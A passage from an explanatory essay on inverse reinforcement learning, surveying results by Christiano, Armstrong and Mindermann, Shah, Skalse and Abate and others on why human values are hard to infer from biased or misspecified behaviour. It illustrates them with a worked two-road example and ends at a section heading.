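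An AI can imitate the person using only the table, but the table doesn't show it how to do better. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better model, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. An AI that is supposed to outperform people must discard some of their behaviour and keep the rest, and its model of human error determines what it discards. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

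Whether an AI should correct the traveller who takes the long road 90 per cent of the time depends on whether the short-road trips are mistakes. If the traveller is Boltzmann-rational, they are mistakes, and an AI can correct them by always choosing the long road. Under the economists' model, they are not mistakes, because on those days something only the traveller can feel, such as a sore foot, makes the short road the better choice. An AI that always chooses the long road then makes the traveller worse off by about 0.1 per trip. Both models predict the same mixture of trips from the same reward, so predictive accuracy cannot settle whether the AI should correct the traveller.

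Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Designing a city or running a company is different, because the consequences spread far beyond any simple domain. Christiano also doubts that a principled theory of the mind would help. The most likely answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hoping to help people wants to know. Or cognitive science might show that the question was badly defined.

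This is an argument about difficulty, not a proof. It shows that accuracy is the wrong test for an error model, but researchers might still find a better test.

### Misreading a person who is not making a mistake

*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes three ways an observer can misjudge a person's values even when the person is behaving sensibly.

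The observer may be wrong about the person's options. An observer who doesn't realise that a ferry is full may conclude that a traveller who fails to board it dislikes ferries. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow as a choice, that label already assumes the blow is evidence about the pilot's values.

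The observer may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge will conclude that the person wanted a walk, since nobody who knew the café was closed would have gone there for a drink.

Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if it gets two days wrong for some other reason, it is less accurate than the first model and will be rejected. The first model then fails as soon as a short cut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

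Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the correct model to eventually outperform others by predicting finer details, such as which parts of the task the person takes most care over, but they warn against relying on this. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models without that structure predicted the next word better.

Christiano's complete table would clear up several of these errors. The observer could look up what the person does after hearing that the café has closed or discovering the short cut. But the table would not help with another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well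 across a huge range of imaginary situations. Most people would still hesitate to say that an assistant serves Bob's values by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They would hesitate because of a judgement based on what they know about addiction, which the table does not contain.

### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They represent a person's planner as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy π. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, and has to find a planner and a reward that together produce π:

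p(R) = π.

But every reward passes this test. For any reward R, we can define p as the planner that returns π whatever reward it is given, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour can't rule out any reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out a few "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy. The table shows these pairs for a traveller who always takes the long road, along with the exact opposite of the original explanation.

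| Planner | Reward | What an AI that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the policy with the highest return | The original: 5 for the short road, 0 and 8 for the legs of the long one | Take the long road |
| Indifferent: takes the long road whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else | Copy the traveller |
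| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the traveller does, 0 for anything else | Take the short road |
| Anti-rational: picks the policy with the lowest return | The original with every sign reversed | Take the short road |

The last row describes a traveller who hates reaching G, hates arriving by the long road most of all, and always chooses the option they consider worst. It fits the behaviour exactly as well as the first row.

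If every reward remains possible, then whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Comparing a reward with its negative shows why the bound holds. The original reward puts the long road 2.2 ahead, and the negated one puts it 2.2 behind. An AI that takes the long road with probability p has a regret of 2.2(1 − p) under the first and 2.2p under the second. These add up to 2.2 for any p, so one of them is always at least 1.1. Applying the same argument to the reward with the largest possible regret gives the general bound. An AI could keep its regret down to half the maximum by tossing a coin between the roads, which doesn't require watching the traveller.

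Observing an agent in more environments may not separate its values from its mistakes. Amin and Singh could identify an agent's reward by moving the walls of a maze, but only because they assumed that the agent was optimal. Suppose an agent heads for square x wherever the walls are. A competent agent that wants to reach x would do this, but so would an agent that wants to avoid x and always chooses the worst policy for avoiding it. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R in every possible maze, so the two agents never behave differently. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard this ambiguity as worse than the familiar kinds, which an observer could in principle remove by experiment.

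They also apply their notation to manipulation. Suppose someone sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. On one reading, the person is still rational and has a reward that favours the product after seeing the advertisement. On another, their reward is unchanged and the advertisement has disrupted their planning. Both readings predict the purchase, but an AI that adopted the first would count every successful manipulation as a satisfied preference.

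### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. A brief extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy.
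2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, for example, they are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and "set the reward to 0".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair, including the true one, into a pair with the opposite reward, so these two are also about equally long.

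Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. The argument largely holds when simplicity takes into account how long a program runs. Judging only the reward's simplicity favours the reward of 0, and judging only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would still allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

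Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to encode a lot about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what these people want must specify how much of each price was bias and how much was taste. The degenerate pairs do not contain this information, and it is not obvious how to extract it from behaviour, since people disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

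This conjecture was the main concern of one referee at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. According to the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), the referee objected that the draft did not justify assuming that facts about bias stay complex once the policy is known, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The referee also thought the regret result added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and advised putting more weight on the simplicity argument. Another referee complained that the paper was about human irrationality but contained no evidence from humans.

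The argument still has a gap, because the degenerate pairs can all be almost as short as the shortest pair without any of them being the shortest. If people do work by planning towards a reward, the true pair might be the most compact way to generate their behaviour. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the true pair to produce the policy, which would make it slightly longer. Even a small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than the true pair starts out about a million times less likely.

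The gap is harder to exploit for the pair with the opposite reward, because the programming language determines which of the two pairs is shorter. Many optimisation programs can only minimise, so their users maximise a quantity by minimising its negative. In a language with the same restriction, the shortest description of a competent person might well be a minimiser with the signs of the reward reversed. An AI that took this reversed reward to be what the person wants would pursue the opposite. The conjecture about the complexity of human values is therefore open to doubt, but simplicity alone does not safely distinguish a reward from its negative.

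### Assumptions that people already make

People work out what others want all the time, as Shah pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If someone picks an apple over an orange, the theorem allows that they love oranges and are biased towards choosing the opposite of what they want. Nobody takes this explanation seriously, so people must be making assumptions that exclude it, and these may be fairly simple. Shah suggested two. The first is that people choose nearly optimally when the consequences are obvious, which rules out the anti-rational planner. The second is that they become less likely to find the best option as a decision requires more computation.

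Shah thinks people separate others' values from their mistakes by using themselves as a model of how others plan. Someone who doesn't enjoy dancing to hip-hop can still infer that a stranger dancing to it does, because they know that they too do things they like. This works less well when people differ more. Shah, who has lived in India and the United States, said Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations.

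Armstrong and Mindermann agree with much of this. They say their result is "no reason for despair", and conclude from people's everyday success at working out what others want that humans must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The two sides therefore accept the same theorem and differ mainly over how hard the assumptions will be to write down. Everyday success is only limited evidence about this. Agreement about what someone wants shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. People also rarely need to know a stranger's values well enough to run that person's life better than they do.

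One possible normative assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but the opponent has been betting very confidently. The player calls. The player may want the money and have calculated from the cards that a win is likely. Or the player may be in love with the opponent, hope to flatter them by losing, and infer from their confidence that they have the better hand. The call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. An observer who could see the player's reasoning could tell the rewards apart by checking whether the player relied on the cards or on the opponent's manner. But the observer would first have to know which processes in the player's brain represent the cards and which represent the opponent.

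Another approach is to assume a value for one unknown to learn another. Rawat and Rust explain that a person's choices alone do not determine their reward, beliefs and discount factor all at once, but can help reveal their beliefs if analysts treat the reward as known.

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more about that person's preferences than about a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards, worth 4 and 1. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer cannot tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

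### Learning biases from simulated people

Listing every human bias by hand seems hopeless, so an obvious alternative is for a machine to learn the biases and the reward together. Shah writes that this can't be done "without more assumptions" in a note introducing Armstrong's forum version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions would be enough.

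A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A model that treats the student as noisily rational cannot be used to determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. If an AI attributed the student's late nights of writing to a weakness for immediate pleasure, it might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

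The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One kind was optimal and another was short-sighted. A third was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and a fourth was underconfident. Two more gave too much weight to the near future. The naive one stopped at tempting small rewards on its way to a large one, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner, computing a policy from a map and a reward.

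Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the anti-rational planner, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.
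- The demonstrator's reward is known for some tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, froze it, and used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

To score each method, they had an ideal planner optimise the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each demonstrator.

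| Method | Reward obtained, six noise-free demonstrators | Reward obtained, six noisy demonstrators | Reward obtained, all twelve | Actions of the optimal demonstrator predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% | 64% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
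| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% | 61% |
| Exact planning model in place of the network | 96% | 48% | 72% | 26% |
| Learned planner with neither further assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% | 72% |

Under either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one. Without any such assumption, the method recovered almost nothing, and a variant that alternated between training the planner and training the reward scored −4 per cent. Shah explained in a December 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, that rewards and penalties in these grids roughly balance, so optimising a random reward would also earn about zero.

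The last column supports Christiano's argument. The version with neither assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's behaviour best but learned nothing useful about its reward. The exact planning model made the worst predictions, yet recovered 98 per cent of the reward from the same demonstrator. A designer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the one that failed to learn the reward, although prediction scores are only a rough guide in these grids because several actions are often equally good.

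Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning demonstrators' biases was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. This is true of the noise-free demonstrators, where the exact model scored 96 per cent and the learned planners 87. It is not true of the noisy ones, where the exact model obtained only about half as much reward as the learned planners.

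It is also unclear how far the results would carry over to people. All the demonstrators were simulated and most were fairly competent, so the assumption that they were near-optimal was close to true by design. Shah noted in the AXRP interview that success depended mostly on finding the single most rewarding square, which is much easier than working out everything a person values. Shah had expected known rewards to help far more than they did. By the time of the interview, Shah doubted that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI.

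Shah had also come to see more merit in the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but could choose any. However, the model treats consistent mistakes as preferences. For example, someone who always wears a seat belt but eats a lot of cake might appear to object to dying in a car crash but not to dying from an illness caused by cake. There is a separate dispute about how much damage such misreadings do.

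Assuming that some rewards are known has since led to better results. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. It came close to the highest possible score on the 2019 benchmark. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when these were extremely poor. They also prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible guess, provided that it is used on behaviour from the same distribution as its training data.

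Meeting that condition is difficult outside a laboratory, and so is obtaining the known rewards. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, mentioned a trick from experimental economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this is true only of people who weigh probabilities correctly, which is itself an assumption about their planner. For simple tasks, a researcher can assign the goal, such as which cup to reach for, and record how a volunteer goes about it. But a researcher can't assign Bob an attitude to smoking in the same way.

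## Whether a wrong model of behaviour does more damage than ambiguity

Nobody expects a perfect model of how people turn their values into behaviour, so the practical question is how accurate it must be. Skalse and Abate think misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, but "practically insurmountable" if a slight error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. In the second case, misspecification would be a worse obstacle than ambiguity, which does little harm in a fixed environment when the model is right.

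### Which errors a model can absorb

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate define what it means for a model to survive being wrong. Let f be the learner's behaviour model and g the way the demonstrator really behaves. Both turn a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward R′ that would explain it under f:

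f(R′) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they give the same ordering of all policies. The definition also requires that inference with f would yield an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can explain any policy the demonstrator might follow.

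By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is robust, because it finds the right best policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The traveller who takes the best road except on one trip in ten, when the choice is random, takes the long road on 95 per cent of trips. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers that the long road is better, but it estimates the difference as ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, when the real difference could be 0.1 or 100.

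The policy order is more fragile. If there is also a coastal road worth 6, this traveller takes it as often as the short road worth 5, so the learner rates the two equally. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to recover the policy order only if its sole error is a wrong β. That error scales every gap by the same factor, which does not change the order.

Even the two standard models of noisy choice are not interchangeable. Suppose M has ten onward roads, each worth 4, so that going through M is worth 3.6 and the short road is better. An MCE traveller with a bonus weight of 1 values M at 4 + ln 10, about 6.3, and goes there on 66 per cent of trips. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then wrongly infers that going through M is better.

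The optimality model tolerates no misspecification at all. If a traveller sometimes takes the short road by mistake, a learner that treats every observed action as optimal has to conclude that the roads are equally good. The Boltzmann model does better because it also infers the sizes of the gaps, which it can misread without changing the best policy. (An online summary by Skalse suggests that less ambiguous models are less robust, but these results point the other way.)

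The result that a wrong β is tolerable assumes unlimited data from a single source. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) considers a robot that can ask for several kinds of feedback. If the robot wrongly assumes that people are rational when they give demonstrations, it infers the reward poorly. If it has learned how unreliable the demonstrations are, it asks for comparisons instead and gets closer to what the person wants.

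### How a wrong discount makes ambiguity dangerous

Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping leaves a behaviour model's predictions unchanged, the model is not robust to even a slight error in the discount, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for errors in the transition dynamics if next-state redistribution leaves the predictions unchanged. All three standard models meet both conditions. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for discounts because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

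The two-road example shows how the damage arises. The traveller uses γ = 0.9, and noisy choices reveal that the long road is better by 2.2. Fix the reward for the short road at 5, and let m be the reward from M to G, which the choices do not identify. A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 needs the two legs of the long road to add up to 7.2 at that discount, so it infers

reward from S to M = 7.2 − 0.5m.

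If it then plans with the correct γ of 0.9, it values the long road at

7.2 − 0.5m + 0.9m = 7.2 + 0.4m.

| Value of m the learner settles on | Inferred reward from S to M | Long road's value at γ = 0.9 | Road chosen | Long road's value had the learner assumed γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the true value) | 3.2 | 10.4 | Long | 7.2 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Long | 7.2 |
| −5 | 9.7 | 5.2 | Long | 7.2 |
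| −10 | 12.2 | 3.2 | Short | 7.2 |

The learner chooses wrongly when m is below −5.5. With the right discount, it would infer a reward of 7.2 − 0.9m for the first leg, and the long road would be worth 7.2 whatever the value of m.

The distortion of 0.4m is the error in the discount multiplied by the reward that the data don't determine. With the correct discount, or with m known to be 8, the learner would take the long road. An error of 0.01 in the discount can do the same damage only if m is below −220. Because Skalse and Abate put no limit on m, they can prove that no error is small enough to be safe.

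Wrong beliefs about the dynamics work the same way. Suppose the short road ends in the ditch one time in five, but the learner thinks it is one time in ten. Let d be the reward for landing in the ditch. The learner fits the short road's average of 5 using the wrong odds. When it later plans with the right odds, it values the road at about 4.4 + 0.11d. If it has inferred a d above 25, it takes the short road because it wrongly believes the traveller places a high value on landing in the ditch. The transfer theorem relies on the same mechanism, but here the shift is between the real environment and the learner's model of it.

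A wrong discount does not always lead to a wrong choice, even when m is extreme. A learner that both infers and plans with γ = 0.5 values the long road at 7.2 whatever m is, and takes it. The two errors cancel because the system is repeating the traveller's most common choice. This learner still fails Skalse and Abate's test, which compares the learned and true rewards under the same discount. Their stricter test matters for a system that has to do more than repeat familiar choices, because the errors may no longer cancel when the map changes.

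### How far a slightly wrong model can lead

The test in the first paper treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it can't tell a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate acknowledged this, writing that a nearly correct discount would "presumably" give similar policies. Their ICLR 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the test with their 0-to-1 distance between rewards. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs.

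Even under the new measure, no model of the kinds described above can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small. The learned reward may therefore be no closer to the true one than a reward picked at random.

Skalse and Abate also asked what happens if the demonstrator's policy differs slightly from the model's prediction in some unspecified way. For Boltzmann and MCE models, they prove that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be less than the maximum. Suppose a traveller prefers the long road by 0.01. At β = 1, this traveller takes it 50.25 per cent of the time and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent, so a deviation of half a percentage point is enough to make the learner mistake one for the other.

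Excluding rewards close to zero does not solve the problem, because a reward can be large without creating large differences between policies. Shaping with Φ(M) = 100 adds 90 to one leg of the long road and subtracts 100 from the other, but the gap is still 0.01.

This last result is less alarming than it sounds. The distance measures regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, so it counts a loss of 0.01 as total failure when 0.01 is the most the traveller could lose. A traveller who barely cares which road they take loses almost nothing by taking the wrong one. The wrong-discount example is more serious, because the traveller loses 2.2.

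### People whose patience changes

Exponential discounting may be the wrong model. Behavioural scientists have found that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine what can be inferred about the rewards of agents that don't discount exponentially.

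They give the example of someone with k = 1 who is considering a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than staying at home for 0. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

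An observer therefore has to know how the person handles a change of mind. A resolute person joins a gym and exercises as planned. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees going home and so never joins. An observer who mistook a naive member for a resolute one could explain the joining and going home only by concluding that the person likes paying for memberships.

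Even an observer who models behaviour correctly may not learn enough from it. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where tasks must end within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of a hyperbolic discounter does not determine which policy would be best under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

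In the two-road example, a traveller with k = 1 gives the second leg a weight of 1/2. Suppose noisy choices again reveal a gap of 2.2, but the learner now models the traveller perfectly. It still infers 7.2 − 0.5m for the first leg. If it regards the impatience as a weakness and plans with γ = 0.9 on the traveller's behalf, it still gets 7.2 + 0.4m, and cannot tell whether the long road is better without knowing m. An AI that is meant to correct a bias, and not just reproduce it, can therefore run into ambiguity because it has modelled the bias correctly.

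Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

### Experiments with biased and inattentive people

Worst-case theorems do not show how much damage typical errors do. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner observed up to 30 steps and updated its belief about which reward was true.

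When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, its estimate of their rewards could end up less accurate than before it had observed any behaviour. In one grid, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is too far away for them to consider. The learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

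A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, treating someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead as someone with a low discount factor. This is compatible with the theorem about wrong discounts, because the learner had only 64 rewards to choose from, all modest in size, and could not settle on anything like m = −220.

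In a driving simulation, the learner knew exactly how the driver planned and had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. The table shows how much of the learner's initial uncertainty was removed by observing the driver, and how well a second learning method recovered the reward. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Uncertainty removed | Similarity of learned to true reward | Normalised return from using the learned reward |
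|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 41% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 0.3% | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The most far-sighted driver merged between the other two cars whatever the reward was, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With a correct model of their irrationality, their behaviour therefore left less ambiguity about the reward than a more rational driver's would have. The last column also shows that the error in the learned reward can be a poor guide to the harm. At seven steps the learned reward bore little resemblance to the true one, but the return was only modestly lower.

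People may also choose badly because they overlook something. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who notices only the flashier and more expensive of two packets of peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They simulated such mistakes on four grids containing lava. A person picked the best demonstration from a limited set, and the robot assumed the choice came from a different set. Regret here is how much worse the robot did than it would have done knowing the real set, so it can be negative. Each row covers 24 runs.

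| Could the person choose the best demonstration? | Set the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so in a typical run the error did no harm. A few disastrous runs account for the average in the last row, and the worst had a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the best route available to the person may be the worst of the routes the robot assumes were available. One simulated person had only two terrible routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter and safer routes had been available, and concluded that the person wanted a long route with as much lava as possible.

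Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the last row less likely. But they drew most of the sets at random, so the medians do not show how often real people overlook their best option. When they instead simulated a plausible bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

### When small errors stay small

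The most optimistic results come from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward by a list of parameters and prove that, on average over data sets,

squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the assumed policy predicts the real one. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of human behaviour should lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

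For a wrong discount, they show that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount. The bound is very loose. In the two-road example, with two actions and rewards of at most 8, assuming a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9 gives a bound of 256, while the actual divergence is about 0.9. But the bound falls to zero as the assumed discount approaches the true one, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out such a guarantee.

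The two results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data fit only one reward. In the two-road example, the effect of misspecification depends on identifiability, although they regard the two as "orthogonal". Suppose the learner already knows that the reward from S to M is 0. If it assumes γ = 0.5, it solves 0.5m = 7.2 and infers that m is 14.4 instead of 8. If it assumes 0.89, it infers 8.09. The error in m shrinks steadily as the error in the discount shrinks, and the learner takes the long road in both cases. A small error in the discount can accompany an arbitrarily large error in the value of the road only when the reward for the first leg is also unknown.

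Hong and colleagues also tested their prediction on Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played. The experiment is good evidence that real human errors need not be catastrophic for reward inference, but the learner had to infer only one number, so it did not test what happens when many rewards fit the same behaviour.

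They also show that, when actions vary continuously, any finite data set allows for a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model but leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their positive theorem has a condition that fails in a simple navigation problem, and they warn that relying on the theorem in such cases could lead to catastrophically bad inferences. Skalse and Abate add that two sets of parameters can be very close and still give opposite rankings of all policies.

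Worst cases matter less if they require rewards that nobody is likely to have. Skalse and Abate accept that a single counterexample is enough to fail their test. Their first paper shows that restricting the possible rewards hardly changes the positive results but may remove the negative ones. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount does not affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm. Skalse's online summary is less cautious and calls the effect of prior knowledge about the reward insubstantial.

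The follow-up explains how to use a prior. If a set of plausible rewards contains the true one with 95 per cent probability, the learner always picks from that set when it can, and the model is robust within it, then the guarantee holds with at least 95 per cent probability. Skalse and Abate do not work this out for any realistic prior, but the two-road example shows how a prior could help. If all rewards lie within ±10, a learner that assumes any discount from 0.51 to 0.9 will take the long road. If they lie within ±100, the assumed discount has to be at least 0.88, so a designer who knows less about the reward needs a more accurate model.

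### Whether one problem is binding

Misspecification would be the problem to solve first if reducing ambiguity did not help until the behaviour model improved. This is true of some errors, such as the one in the peanut example, where the robot would be just as wrong if its data were consistent with only one reward. It is also true of a system that learns from noisy choices and stays in a fixed environment, because ambiguity alone does it no harm there.

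Errors in the discount or dynamics do not do more damage than ambiguity. A designer who can bound the reward, or already knows some of it, can tolerate these errors without correcting them. A perfect model also does not remove ambiguity, as the example of the hyperbolic traveller shows. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator's behaviour is too ambiguous for a learner with the correct model, no wrong model is guaranteed to do better.

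For most ambitious uses, then, each problem makes the other worse, and this affects the usual remedy for ambiguity. Observing the traveller under a second discount of 0.5 identifies m as 8, but only if the learner knows both discounts. If it knows that the first is 0.9 but believes that the second is 0.7, it solves

y + 0.9m = 7.2 and y + 0.7m = 4,

where y is the reward from S to M. The only solution is y = −7.2 and m = 16. The ambiguity has gone, but the answer is wrong. If a new road worth 12 opened from M to G, the learner would reject it in favour of the old one, which is really worth 8.

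More data than the learner needs for identification can expose the mistake. Suppose the learner also watches the traveller at a discount it knows to be 0.3. From the reward it has inferred, it predicts that the traveller will take the long road on fewer than one in a thousand trips, but the traveller takes it on about 7 per cent of them. No single reward fits all three sets of choices, so something in the model must be wrong. This check catches only errors that produce contradictions between environments, so it would miss Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational traveller, who behaves exactly like a rational one under every discount.

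## Catastrophes that demonstrators never visit

When people always avoid a disaster, their behaviour shows that it is worth avoiding, but not how bad it would be. The better they are at avoiding it, the less an observer learns about it. A system trained on their behaviour can therefore make every familiar choice correctly and still greatly underestimate how bad the disaster would be. This error matters only when the system faces a new kind of risk.

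### What avoidance reveals

The earlier result about optimal demonstrators assumed that an observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. In practice, the observer sees journeys that pass through only some states. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward fits these journeys if and only if the demonstrator's actions, and no others, are optimal in the states the demonstrator visits. In unvisited states, any action could be optimal. The journeys constrain those states only by requiring that any action leading to them from a visited state be worse than what the demonstrator did.

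Suppose a path leads from S to a quarry that the traveller never enters. Let e be the reward for stepping into the quarry and V the value of being there. The long road is worth 7.2, so the traveller's behaviour shows only that

e + 0.9V < 7.2.

If e is 0, V could be 7 or −1,000,000. V could even be 1,000, as long as e is below −892.8. The traveller would then value the quarry highly but avoid it because the way in is so bad. A system that found another way in would go straight to the quarry under this reward and stay away under the others.

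The inequality sets an upper limit on how good the quarry can be, but no lower limit. If the quarry is a disaster, an observer can't tell from the journeys how bad it is.

### A disaster of unknown size

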